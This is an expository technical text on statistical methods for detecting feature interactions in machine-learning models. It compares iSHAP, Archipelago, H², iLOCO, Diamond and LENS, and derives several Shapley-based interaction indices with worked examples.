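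The usual rule sets the threshold ε in proportion to the smallest absolute output among a few random inputs. Sun and colleagues used ten inputs and a factor of 10^−12, so the threshold allows for little more than rounding error. Adding a constant to the model's output would change the threshold without changing any interaction. The rule worked on all 15 partly separable problems in one of their two benchmarks. In the other, the threshold was too low for one problem, so the algorithm put all variables in one group, and too high for two, where the algorithm missed interactions. A later version of the algorithm improved the grouping by adapting the threshold to the function's value and the number of variables, according to *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024).

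A threshold for rounding error suits interventional games with fixed background rows. For conditional games, where estimation errors are much larger, Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied widely. They also do not correct for the number of tests, although a single false positive can permanently merge two groups.

### iSHAP's test for pairs

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, also divide the features into groups, but they start from pairs. Their method, iSHAP, considers the joint effect of i and j in the presence of a coalition S that contains neither:

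δ_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

(Xu and colleagues use the opposite sign.) Each of the other features is in S with probability 1/2. The null hypothesis is that the mean of δ_ij(S) is zero.

To test whether features i and j interact, iSHAP draws random cases from the data, sets a random half of the features in each to their observed values, and runs the model once per case. It sorts the outputs into four sets according to which of the two features have their observed values. Welch's t-test, a t-test for samples with unequal variances, then checks whether the joint effect computed from the four averages is zero. If the test rejects this, iSHAP draws an edge between i and j in an interaction graph.

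The same runs can test every pair, but every other feature adds noise to each run. If the features in the running example follow standard normal distributions, detecting the joint effect of x2 and x3 with 95% probability at a significance level of 0.01 would take about 270 runs. If all four coalitions instead share one background row, four runs are enough to prove the interaction, because the background noise can no longer cause a false positive.

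Xu and colleagues tested each pair at a significance level of 0.01 in their synthetic experiments and describe no correction for multiple tests. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so a model without interactions would get about two false edges on average. With 100 features, the largest number they tried, there would be about 50, so each feature would have one on average. At roughly this density, random edges start to connect a large share of the features. A Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs would lower the level to about 0.00005 and require more runs to detect real interactions.

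### From the graph to a partition

False edges do less harm than they would in *Shapley Sets*, because iSHAP doesn't have to merge features that share an edge. The graph only limits which partitions it considers: within each group, every two features must have a path between them. Among these partitions, iSHAP looks for the one that minimises

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ · Σ |S|(|S| − 1)/2

where both sums run over the groups S, and the model's average output is 0. The first term measures how far the groups' values are from adding up to the prediction. The second charges λ for each pair of features in the same group, since otherwise one group of all features would always be optimal.

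In the running example with λ = 0.005, three separate features give (3 − 1)² = 4, the partition {1}, {2, 3} gives 0.005, and one group of all three gives 0.015. The second value is the lowest, so iSHAP pairs x2 with x3. Each group's credit is its Shapley value in a game where the groups are the players. iSHAP also reports how much of a group's value comes from interaction, so for the admissions rule, a reader would see 2 − 2 instead of 0.

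The right λ depends on the scale of the output. If the model predicts a probability, grouping a pair with a joint effect of 0.07 reduces the squared error by 0.0049, which is too little to offset a penalty of 0.005.

The number of possible partitions grows from 115,975 for 10 features to about 52 trillion for 20. The exact search tries every partition the graph allows. The greedy search starts with each feature in its own group, repeatedly makes the merge that improves the objective most, and stops when no merge improves it.

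The greedy search can stop too early. For the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean 0, every coalition except the full one has the value 0. Merging any two features leaves the error at 1 and adds a penalty, so the search stops with three separate features. The exact search would group all three, giving an objective of 0.015.

### What Assumption 1 leaves out

Xu and colleagues justify the pruning by assuming that if v(A ∪ B) = v(A) + v(B) for disjoint feature sets A and B, then v(A′ ∪ B′) = v(A′) + v(B′) for all subsets A′ of A and B′ of B (their Assumption 1). They show that this holds for the interventional value function when the model is a sum of a function of A and a function of B, and for the conditional value function if the features are also independent.

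But the equation can hold at one input even if the model doesn't split in this way. For x1·x3 − x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the sets {3} and {1, 2} satisfy it because their separate and joint values are all 0, but {3} and {1} have a joint value of 1. So Assumption 1 fails here, and this is the kind of case *Shapley Sets* can miss. The pairwise tests of iSHAP would find both interactions, with mean effects of 1 and −1. But its objective would keep all three features separate, because their individual values add up to the prediction. A user would have to look at the graph to see the interactions with x3.

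The pairwise test also misses interactions whose effects average to zero. Let m({i, j}) = 1 and m({i, j, k}) = −2, with all other coefficients zero. The joint effect of i and j is 1 without k and −1 with k, so its mean is zero. More data would not help, because the null hypothesis is true. The graph still connects i and j through k, because the pairs {i, k} and {j, k} each have a mean effect of −1.

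In a majority vote among three features, coalitions of two or three have the value 1, so each pair has a joint effect of 1 without the third feature and −1 with it. These effects cancel, so no edges remain and iSHAP finds three separate features. *Shapley Sets* separates whichever feature comes first, with a credit of 0, and groups the other two, with a credit of 1, although all three play identical roles.

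Xu and colleagues prove that two features interact if their mean interaction is nonzero. Their pruning also treats a zero mean as a sign of no interaction, and they acknowledge that it may wrongly rule out a pair with a zero mean if no path connects the two features.

### Testing a mean and testing a variance

Fourier coefficients show exactly what the t-test leaves out. For a random S,

mean of δ_ij(S) = 4 · v̂({i, j})

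mean of δ_ij(S)² = 16 · Σ v̂(T)², over all T that contain i and j

The mean joint effect depends only on the pair's own coefficient. The mean squared joint effect equals the variance of the joint effect plus its squared mean, so it is zero only if the joint effect is zero in every coalition. In the majority vote, all pairwise coefficients are 0 and the three-way coefficient is 1/4, so the mean joint effect is 0 and the mean squared joint effect is 16 × (1/4)² = 1. The single-feature test avoids cancellation in the same way, because it measures the variance of marginal contributions.

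Noisy evaluations inflate a mean of squares, as in the single-feature test, but they don't bias the mean of δ_ij(S), so the t-test is easier to use with fresh background rows.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, a method that squares the joint effect of each pair of features. Absent features take their values from one reference input. Averaging over all coalitions would take too many evaluations, so Archipelago uses only two, one with none of the other features present and one with all of them. For 20 features, scoring all pairs takes 422 evaluations. In the majority vote, the two joint effects are 1 and −1, and their squares average 1. Archipelago then merges pairs that share a feature into larger groups.

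In a test with 40 features, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly for all four artificial functions. Several other detectors, including a two-way analysis of variance and the Shapley interaction index, did little better than chance on three of them. Those three functions contain conditions that up to 20 features must meet together. For a pair in a 20-feature condition, only one in 262,144 random coalitions, on average, contains all the other 18 features, so squaring alone would not have found these pairs. But Tsang and colleagues designed the functions to suit the two coalitions Archipelago uses, and it could miss an interaction that appears only in mid-sized coalitions.

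Archipelago also avoids a threshold by keeping a fixed number of top-ranked pairs, three for the example sentences and five for chest X-rays. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting regions in images, fixes the number of sets at five in its comparison with Archipelago. Fixing the number is convenient but doesn't show how many of the interactions are real.

### How well iSHAP worked

Xu and colleagues generated random functions of 4 to 100 features that split into known groups, with a product or a sine inside each group. They compared iSHAP with nSHAP, which scores every subset of features. For up to 10 features, where nSHAP finished within ten minutes, iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately. The pairwise test raised iSHAP's accuracy (the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false groups) by 47% for the greedy search and 20% for the exact search, and cut their running times by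 53% and 95%.

The greedy search did almost as well as the exact one. The choice of features probably helped, since most had means well above 0. Two members of a three-way product then usually have a joint effect even without the third, so the greedy search can merge them based on that effect.

The team also used explanations to predict a model's output for new cases, across seven datasets and five types of model. They mixed the features of two cases at random and added up the credits from each case's explanation. On the Credit dataset, iSHAP reached an R² of 0.9 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, nSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around each case. But the team redrew any mixture that broke up one of iSHAP's groups, so the experiment doesn't show how well iSHAP predicts a change to only part of a group, where its joint credits are least informative.

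One example is a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, from a dataset of 1,540 hospital patients. SHAP credited high blood pressure with adding 7.1 percentage points to the patient's predicted chance of survival, although it is a known risk factor. iSHAP grouped it with age and diabetes, and attributed 10.2 points to their individual effects and 18.6 to their interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that diabetes and high blood pressure affect the prediction less when a patient is younger than most in the data. The greedy version of iSHAP took less than a second, while nSHAP took 30 minutes and produced 2,516 coefficients.

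Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken (2025) add a user study in the published version of the paper. The results suggest that people find iSHAP more interpretable and trustworthy, but they don't show whether it improves people's decisions.

A user can check a partition from either method with permutation sampling, since the features in a separate group add the same total in every order. In the majority vote, the feature that *Shapley Sets* separates adds 1 if it is added second and 0 otherwise, so two random orders have a 4/9 chance of revealing the mistake. Kernel SHAP estimates are unsuitable for this check because *Shapley Values* shows that their group totals can vary even when the groups are correct.

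## Testing whether an interaction holds across a dataset

The tests so far concern a single prediction. An insurer who wants to add an interaction to a price formula, or a biologist who wants to report one, needs to know whether it holds across a dataset. Three null hypotheses (statements that a test tries to reject) are easy to confuse here:

- The game of one prediction is additive in feature i, which means that the Shapley residual r_i is zero.
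- The fitted model has no interaction between features j and k on average over the data.
- The learning algorithm would not learn the interaction again from new data.

Only the hypothesis about one prediction concerns the residual. That hypothesis and the one about the fitted model both describe a function that we can evaluate as often as we like, so enough evaluations settle them without statistics. iSHAP needs a t-test for a single prediction only because its runs contain background noise. But whether an algorithm would learn an interaction again depends on data that the model has not seen.

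Tests of different hypotheses can therefore disagree. The running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 with independent features of mean 0, has an additive game at (1, 0, 1), although x2 and x3 interact over the data as a whole. Conversely, in the model x1·x2·x3, all three features have nonzero residuals at (1, 1, 1), but no pair interacts on average because the product averages to 0 over the third feature.

Fitted models also contain interactions that come from noise in the training data and would disappear with another sample. But *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) shows that an interaction that reappears in every sample may still be spurious. Suppose that x1 and x2 are −1 or 1 and the true function is a·x1 + b·x2. A decision tree with three leaves, which splits on x2 only where x1 = 1, predicts −a when x1 = −1 and a + b·x2 otherwise, so its prediction contains the term (b/2)·x1·x2. The tree-fitting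 algorithm will learn that term from every sample, although the true function is additive.

### The average interaction in a fitted model

To measure how a pair interacts on average, one sets features j and k to the values a and b in every row of the data and averages the model's predictions. The result, F(a, b), is the model's partial dependence on the pair. Removing each feature's own average effect leaves an interaction table:

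R(a, b) = F(a, b) − (mean over b) − (mean over a) + (overall mean)

If the features in the running example are −1 or 1 with equal probability, the table's entry for x2 = a and x3 = b is 2·a·b, which is 2 when the two values agree and −2 when they differ. For independent features, each entry is the pair's Möbius coefficient in the interventional game for any input with those two values. The table thus covers the pair's joint effect at all inputs, but it omits the coefficients of larger sets.

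Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced a score for such interactions, H². Let Δ be the mean square of the interaction table and M the mean square of the two features' own effects, added together. Then

H² = Δ / (M + Δ)

The R package *hstats*, which computes the score, describes it as the proportion of two features' joint variability that comes from their interaction. In the running example, x2 and x3 have no average effects of their own, so their H² is 1.

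There is also a version for single features. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) explains that it measures what remains of the predictions after subtracting the average effect of the feature and the average joint effect of all the others, divided by the variance of the predictions. For x2 it is 4/5, which equals the total Sobol' index over the data minus the first-order index. It covers interactions of every order, so it is the closest counterpart of the residual for a whole dataset.

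The denominator makes H² unreliable for ranking pairs. Adding 10·x2 to the running example doesn't change any interaction or residual, but it lowers the pair's H² from 1 to 4/104, or about 0.04. Gao and Sun's example is 10·x1 + x1·x2 with a small error term ε·x3·x4. The real pair, x1 and x2, has an H² of 1/101, while the spurious pair, x3 and x4, has an H² of 1 however small ε is. In general, H² ranks a pair with a larger Δ below one with a smaller Δ exactly when the first pair also has a larger M/Δ.

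Gao and Sun compared rankings of feature pairs on twelve functions with known interactions, using boosted-tree models (XGBoost) and 32 repetitions. When they ranked pairs by Δ alone, the top 15 contained 88% of the true pairs on average, compared with 48% for H². The share was 87% for TreeSHAP, which computes interactions from the structure of the trees, and 72% and 56% for SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap, two other Shapley-based methods. Most of the false pairs in the top 15 for H² joined two features that had no effect on the output.

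*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions in a fitted model without partial dependence. It divides the range of one feature into intervals, moves the feature from one end of its interval to the other in each row, and records the change in the prediction. If the feature has no interactions, the change is the same for every row in an interval, just as a player's marginal contributions are all equal in an additive game. To find which features it interacts with, *SAILS* fits an additive model of the other features to the changes in each interval and runs an F-test for each of them. It then combines each feature's p-values across intervals and corrects for the number of features.

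The team warns that the resulting p-values are only a heuristic. An F-test assumes independent random errors, but the changes come directly from the model and contain no such noise, and the smoothing in the additive models also breaks the test's assumptions. In simulations with known functions, the method still separated interacting features from irrelevant ones with few errors, even when features were correlated. In a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, the p-values for an interaction with solar radiation were below 10^−9 for all six other features, and about 10^−250 for one of them. These are good evidence that the fitted model contains interactions, but not that a model trained on another year would learn them.

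### Refitting the model

To tell real interactions from noise, Friedman and Popescu apply the learning algorithm to data that contain no interactions:

1. Fit an additive model to the original data.
2. Use it to simulate new responses for the same inputs, many times over.
3. Train a full model on each artificial dataset, with exactly the procedure that produced the original model.
4. Compare the original H² with the values from these refits.

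If the original value exceeds nearly all the others, the test rejects the hypothesis that the true function has no interactions. The three-leaf tree should not cause a false rejection, because the refits would contain the same artefact. However, B refits can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), since the original value can at best rank first of B + 1. With 100 refits the minimum is about 0.01, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for hundreds of pairs.

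Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, refit the model without certain features instead. Let Δ_j be the increase in prediction error on test data when a new model has to do without feature j, and Δ_jk the increase when it has to do without both j and k. Their measure is

iLOCO = Δ_j + Δ_k − Δ_jk

Suppose the data follow the running example plus noise, the features have variance 1, and the error is the mean squared error. Without x2, the best possible model can't predict any of the product, so the error rises by 4. Leaving out x3, or both x2 and x3, also raises the error by 4. The contrast for x2 and x3 is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, the variance of their joint effect. For x1 and x2, it is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0.

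For independent features, this contrast adds up the variance of every interaction that contains both j and k, including those with further features. In simulations with a three-way product of x1, x2 and x3, the team expected no interaction between x1 and x2, but one version of iLOCO ranked that pair first in about a quarter of the runs. All three pairs within the product have a positive contrast, so each would come first in about a third of the runs if they were equally strong. That may explain the result, though the team suspected instability from splitting the data.

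Correlation affects the contrast in the opposite direction. If two features are near copies, a model can do without either but not without both, so the contrast is negative. Little and colleagues propose using negative values to find important correlated features. But if a correlated pair also interacts, its contrast may be close to zero.

There are two ways to compute iLOCO. The split version trains models on one half of the data and measures their errors on the other. It needs the full model plus a separate model that leaves out each feature and each pair, which comes to 1,276 models for 50 features. The minipatch version trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the rows and features. To leave out a pair, it averages the models trained without either feature, so it needs no further training. It works only for ensembles of this kind and can't test a model already trained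 in another way.

Both versions give a confidence interval for the contrast. In the team's simulations, 90% intervals contained the true contrast about 90% of the time, given enough data. But the true contrast is a property of the trained models, so chance differences between them can make it nonzero even when the data contain no interaction.

One can also test the data for interactions without a complicated model. In *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling*, Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) fit an additive model that keeps only some of the features, then test whether adding the product of two features improves it. Ordinary p-values would be too small, because the same data determined which features the model keeps. They therefore add random noise to the first fit and calculate p-values that account for this choice.

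### False discoveries and knockoff copies

With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests would miss many real interactions. In large searches, analysts often control the false discovery rate instead. This rate is the expected value of the false discovery proportion, which is the share of returned pairs that do not interact, or 0 if the method returns no pairs. If no pair in the data interacts, the proportion is 1 whenever the method returns anything, so the rate equals the probability of returning at least one pair.

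The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction keeps this rate below a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of all P pairs and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most

r · α / (P · L), with L = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/P

It then keeps the r pairs with the smallest p-values. The factor L, about 7.7 for 1,225 pairs, makes the correction valid under any dependence between the tests, which matters because they all use the same models.

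Diamond, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, controls the false discovery rate without p-values. It works as follows:

1. Create an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. Swapping a feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no further information about the response.
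2. Train a model on the features and knockoffs together.
3. Score every pair with an existing interaction measure, such as TreeSHAP for trees.
4. Predict each pair's score from the importance of its two members, and keep only the part that this prediction doesn't explain.
5. Use the pairs that contain knockoffs to estimate how many of the high-scoring original pairs are false, and choose the lowest cut-off at which the estimated share is at most q.

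Step 4 is the non-additivity distillation. Existing measures tend to give a pair a high score when both features are important individually, even if they don't interact. Knockoffs are never important, so without this step, pairs that include them would score too low to represent pairs of real features that don't interact.

Step 5 estimates the number of false pairs by taking the number of high-scoring pairs with one knockoff and subtracting the number with two. A false pair made of two irrelevant features has two counterparts with one knockoff and one counterpart with two, so the subtraction counts it once. If 20 original pairs, 5 pairs with one knockoff and 1 pair with two exceed the cut-off, the estimated share of false pairs is (5 − 1)/20 = 0.2.

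Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten functions (F1 to F10) that combine interactions of different orders. They used 20,000 rows and 30 features, of which only ten affected the response, and repeated each experiment 20 times with a target false discovery rate of q = 0.2. Diamond kept the rate below this target with every type of model they tried, including neural networks and boosted trees. The rate exceeded the target when they left out distillation, and also when they used three baseline methods.

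The team also reports that Diamond controlled the false discovery rate with deliberately bad knockoffs, made by shuffling each feature separately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated features appear to be independent, and shuffling an independent feature produces an essentially valid knockoff. Correlated features would be a harder test.

On real data, the interactions are mostly unknown. The best check used 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos, for which biologists have an incomplete list of interactions between proteins that control genes. With a standard neural network or boosted trees, three of Diamond's top five pairs were on the list, and with a transformer all five were. In data on 442 diabetes patients, three types of model led to the same top pair, body mass index and triglycerides, but the transformer led to two different pairs. In a mortality dataset,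 the team found support in the literature for three of the top ten pairs. They explain most of the others as indirect, with both features interacting with a third, and acknowledge that Diamond can't separate these from direct interactions.

### Comparing two independently trained models

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, tests directly whether an algorithm learns the same interaction from two separate parts of a dataset. It divides the data into three parts and uses the same algorithm to train a discovery model on the first and a confirmation model on the second. It uses the third part only for testing.

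1. For each pair, compute the interaction table R of the discovery model on a grid of values, usually 12 for each feature. The pair's strength is the square root of the mean square of the table.
2. Compute the same table for the confirmation model, using rows from the third part.
3. Multiply the two tables cell by cell, average the products and divide by the mean square of the discovery table. This replication ratio is 1 if the confirmation model reproduces the pattern exactly and about 0 if it learned nothing similar.
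4. Multiply the ratio by the pair's strength to get the reproduced strength.
5. Test whether the reproduced strength is above a threshold, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs with α = 0.05.

The threshold is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions. If the discovery model has learned the running example exactly, and the confirmation model has the entries 1.5·a·b instead of 2·a·b for x2 and x3, the ratio is 0.75 and the reproduced strength is 1.5. The threshold is 0.5, the largest of 0.5, 0.29 and 0.045, so LENS would keep the pair if the test rows left little doubt.

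The 2% floor is meant to remove artefacts like the three-leaf tree's. Two models from the same algorithm often share faint artefacts, and the replication ratio of a shared artefact can be close to 1 however faint it is. Without the floor, neural networks trained on additive data with 50 features produced an average of 403 false pairs.

Comparing the discovery and confirmation models can show that a highly ranked interaction does not hold across a dataset. In one split of data on 678,013 French car insurance policies, the strongest interaction in the discovery model was between a car's age and brand, and the confirmation model reproduced 78% of it. Most of this interaction came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. The fifth strongest interaction was between the car's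 age and the region, but the confirmation model reproduced only 3% of it, because each model had learned its own regional corrections from small numbers of new cars.

The guarantee on the false discovery rate applies to the user's two trained models, and only as the number of test rows grows large. It doesn't account for how results vary with the random split of the data. For the interaction between the driver's claims record and the car's brand, the replication ratio ranged from 0.08 to 1.00 across five splits. Repeating the split would help show whether an algorithm would usually learn an interaction again, but a guarantee for the combined results would require a new proof.

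### How the methods compared

Gao and Sun compared LENS with the other methods on artificial data with 20,000 rows and 20 repetitions. The "additive" data contain no interactions, and the "sparse" data contain three products of two features. The "copies" data contain one product, x0·x1, along with noisy copies of both features, correlated at 0.9 with the originals. These three datasets have 50 features, and the functions F1 to F10 have 30. The table gives the results for tree-based models. In the last three columns, the first number is the average false discovery proportion and the second is the share of true pairs found.

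| Method | Additive: runs with a false pair | Sparse | Copies | F1 to F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.62 |
| Diamond | 90% | 0.18 / 0.93 | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.31 |
| H² with refits | 100% | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.96 |
| iLOCO, split | 45% | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 100% | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.30 |

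On F1 to F10, Diamond's false discovery rate stayed below its 20% target, as Chen and colleagues had found. On additive data, it returned a false pair in 90% of runs, which put the rate far above the target. In nearly all of these pairs, both features had effects of their own. The trained models had turned a little of those effects into an interaction, which the knockoffs couldn't reproduce. LENS returned a single false pair in 7 of 120 runs with boosted trees and none in the others. These runs included additive data with correlated features and with fewer features.

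The long lists from H² and iLOCO partly reflect different null hypotheses. For a pair of irrelevant features, the split version of iLOCO compares the errors of four separately trained models, which differ slightly by chance. The test therefore correctly rejects the hypothesis that the contrast is exactly zero, even though the data contain no interaction. For H², the 100 refits were too few for any pair to remain significant after the correction, so Gao and Sun replaced the ranks with a normal approximation, which falsely identified many pairs as interacting. The poor result for H² in the table is for this approximation, not for the original test with enough refits.

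The headline result concerns what Gao and Sun call material pairs, whose interaction strength is at least 2% of the function's standard deviation. Of the 104 true pairs in F1 to F10, 64 meet this condition. LENS found 91% of them with boosted trees and all of them with neural networks, compared with 45% to 47% for Diamond. But LENS also uses 2% as its floor, so the definition excludes the pairs that LENS is designed to ignore. With a cut-off of 1%, LENS found 76% to 81% and Diamond 38%. With boosted trees, LENS found 62% of all true pairs and Diamond 31%. Lowering or removing the cut-off therefore reduces the share that LENS finds, but it still finds about twice as many pairs as Diamond.

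Gao and Sun chose the floor using three pilot runs that they left out of the results. Lowering it to 1% let LENS find every material pair, but LENS also returned a false pair in a third of the additive runs with boosted trees and in 45% of those with neural networks. Raising it to 5% removed these errors but reduced the share of material pairs found with boosted trees from 91% to 64%. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.2 made no difference on artificial data. The choice of floor therefore matters more than the choice of α, and an analyst can set the floor to suit the application, for example at a 1% change in an insurance claim rate.

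All the methods made some errors when features were correlated. With boosted trees on the copies data, LENS found the true pair in every run but nearly always added two pairs in which a copy replaced one of the original features. Two of the three pairs were then false, which gives the false discovery proportion of 0.67. Both trained models do contain these extra interactions, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, so the replication test correctly kept them. They count as false only because the function that generated the data does not contain them. Neural networks relied less on the copies, and their false discovery proportion was 0.03. A floor of 10% would remove most of the false pairs from the boosted trees, but also 84% of the material pairs in F1 to F10.

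LENS trains two models regardless of the number of features, but each is trained on only a third of the data. The rest of the computation is prediction. For 50 features, 1,225 pairs with 144 grid cells each and 9,600 rows require about 1.7 billion predictions. The whole run, including training, took about four minutes on one graphics processor. Diamond took about one and a half minutes, H² with 100 refits took 12 minutes, and the split version of iLOCO took 31 minutes. H² would need about 63,000 refits, or about five days, to keep three pairs out of 1,225 using ranks alone.

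On the insurance data, LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairwise interactions on average, and adding them to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. On two credit datasets, where the complicated model was no better than the additive one, LENS kept only two and five pairs on average, and the lists from different splits had little in common.

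## Interaction indices and how they relate to the residual

The methods for datasets return a list of feature pairs that interact on average. Explaining a single prediction requires a similar list for a single game, which an interaction index provides. The index scores the joint effect of each set of features, usually up to a chosen set size k, called the order of the list. The several indices in use can give the same pair in the same game different scores, sometimes with opposite signs.

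### Discrete derivatives

All the indices are built from one quantity. For a set of features S and a coalition C of other features, the discrete derivative of S at C is

Δ_S(C) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(C ∪ L), over all subsets L of S

For a single feature, the derivative is the marginal contribution, and for a pair it is the joint effect δ_ij(C) that iSHAP tests. For three features, it is the amount by which the third changes the joint effect of the other two. In general, the derivative for S is the derivative for S without some member i, computed with i present, minus the same derivative computed with i absent.

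In Möbius coefficients,

Δ_S(C) = Σ m(S ∪ K), over all subsets K of C

When no other features are present, the derivative equals m(S). Each feature added to C adds the coefficients of larger sets. Fumagalli and colleagues call m(S) the pure effect of S, and they call the derivative with all other features present its full effect.

The distinction matters in a three-feature game where v is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The model x1·x2·x3 gives this game at (1, 1, 1) when the features are independent with mean 0. The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is m({1, 2, 3}) = 1. The pair {1, 2} has a derivative of 0 without x3 and 1 with it, so its pure effect is 0 and its full effect is 1, and an index has to combine these into one number.

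### Five indices

The indices below are all linear in the game, treat interchangeable features alike, and satisfy a version of the dummy axiom. Under that axiom, if a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, its own score is that amount, and every larger set that contains it scores 0. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) shows that any index with these properties is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets. Also requiring efficiency leaves only the Shapley value for single features but many candidates for larger sets, so each index needs a further property to determine it uniquely.

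The oldest is the Shapley interaction index. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, trace the idea for pairs to Guillermo Owen, and note that Murofushi and Soneda later rediscovered it. According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), Grabisch extended it to larger sets in 1997, and Grabisch and Roubens gave the first axioms for it in 1999. Their recursive axiom defines the score of a pair as the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. Larger sets follow in the same way. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the formula in Möbius coefficients:

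I(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), over all T that contain S

In the three-feature game, if x2 is always present, x1 and x3 share a value of 1 and x1 gets 1/2. If x2 is absent, x1 gets 0. The score of {1, 2} is therefore 1/2.

The Banzhaf interaction index follows the same recursion but starts from the Banzhaf value, which is the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions. The score of S is the plain average of its discrete derivatives:

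I_B(S) = Σ m(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|), over all T that contain S

Marichal and Mathonet also describe the Banzhaf interaction index I_B(S) as the result of a least-squares fit. It is the Möbius coefficient of S in the game that best approximates v among games with no interactions larger than |S|, with all coalitions weighted equally. It also equals (−2)^|S| times the Fourier coefficient v̂(S). The t-test in iSHAP thus tests whether a pair's Banzhaf interaction index is zero.

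Neither of these two indices is efficient. In the three-feature game, the Shapley values already add up to 1, and the Shapley interaction index assigns another 3/2 to the pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, correct this with n-Shapley values. Sets of size n keep their Shapley interaction index, and smaller sets give up whatever the larger ones now account for. For n = 2, the score of a single feature is

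φ_i − ½ · Σ I({i, j}), over all other features j

For larger n, the corrections use the Bernoulli numbers B_0 = 1, B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6 and so on. Written out in Möbius coefficients, the recursion gives each T that contains S the weight

Σ C(t, j) · B_j / (t − j + 1), for j from 0 to n − |S|, with t = |T| − |S|

At n = 1 these are the Shapley values, and at n = d the Möbius coefficients.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep efficiency and add an axiom called interaction distribution. If a game consists only of a joint effect of T, no proper subset of T with fewer than k members may receive any of it. Together with the shared properties, this leaves a single index of order k:

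- For |S| < k, the score is m(S).
- For |S| = k, it is Σ m(T) / C(|T|, k), over all T that contain S.

The name comes from the Taylor series. The scores below order k correspond to derivatives at the empty coalition, and the scores at order k correspond to the remainder term.

Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, starts from the fact that Shapley values are the best additive fit to a game under certain weights. Tsai and colleagues allow terms up to order k in the fit, and choose the scores E(L) that minimise

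Σ_S μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ E(L))², where the inner sum runs over all L inside S with |L| ≤ k

The fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. They prove that only one choice of weights satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, namely μ(S) proportional to 1/[C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], the same weights as for Shapley values. The solution is

E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ m(T) · C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|)

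where the sum runs over all T that contain S and have more than k members. In the three-feature game with k = 2, a pair gets (2/4)·1·(1/1) = 1/2, and a single feature gets −(1/3)·2·(1/4) = −1/6.

### Why the scores differ in the same game

The table gives the scores for the game that needs all three features.

| Index | Single feature | Pair | Sum of these six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
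| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

By the closed form given earlier, each feature's Shapley residual has a squared norm of 5/12. Computing this norm does not require choosing an order.

For pairs, the indices differ in how they weight the presence of the remaining features. Suppose that each remaining feature is present independently with probability p. The derivative of {1, 2} is 1 when x3 is present and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. The Banzhaf index fixes p at 1/2, which gives a value of 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages over all p between 0 and 1 with equal weight, which also gives 1/2. Faith-Shap of order 2 uses the weight 6p(1 − p), which gives more weight to medium-sized coalitions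 and again results in 1/2. Shapley–Taylor of order 2 uses 2(1 − p), which gives more weight to small coalitions and results in 1/3.

The agreement on 1/2 is a coincidence that occurs with three features. In a game that requires all four of its features, the average derivative of a pair is p², and the scores are 1/4 for Banzhaf, 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 for Faith-Shap and 1/6 for Shapley–Taylor.

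Random orders also explain the difference between 1/2 and 1/3. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player, so x3 comes before it in half of the orders. In Shapley–Taylor the two features arrive separately, so x3 comes before both in a third of the orders.

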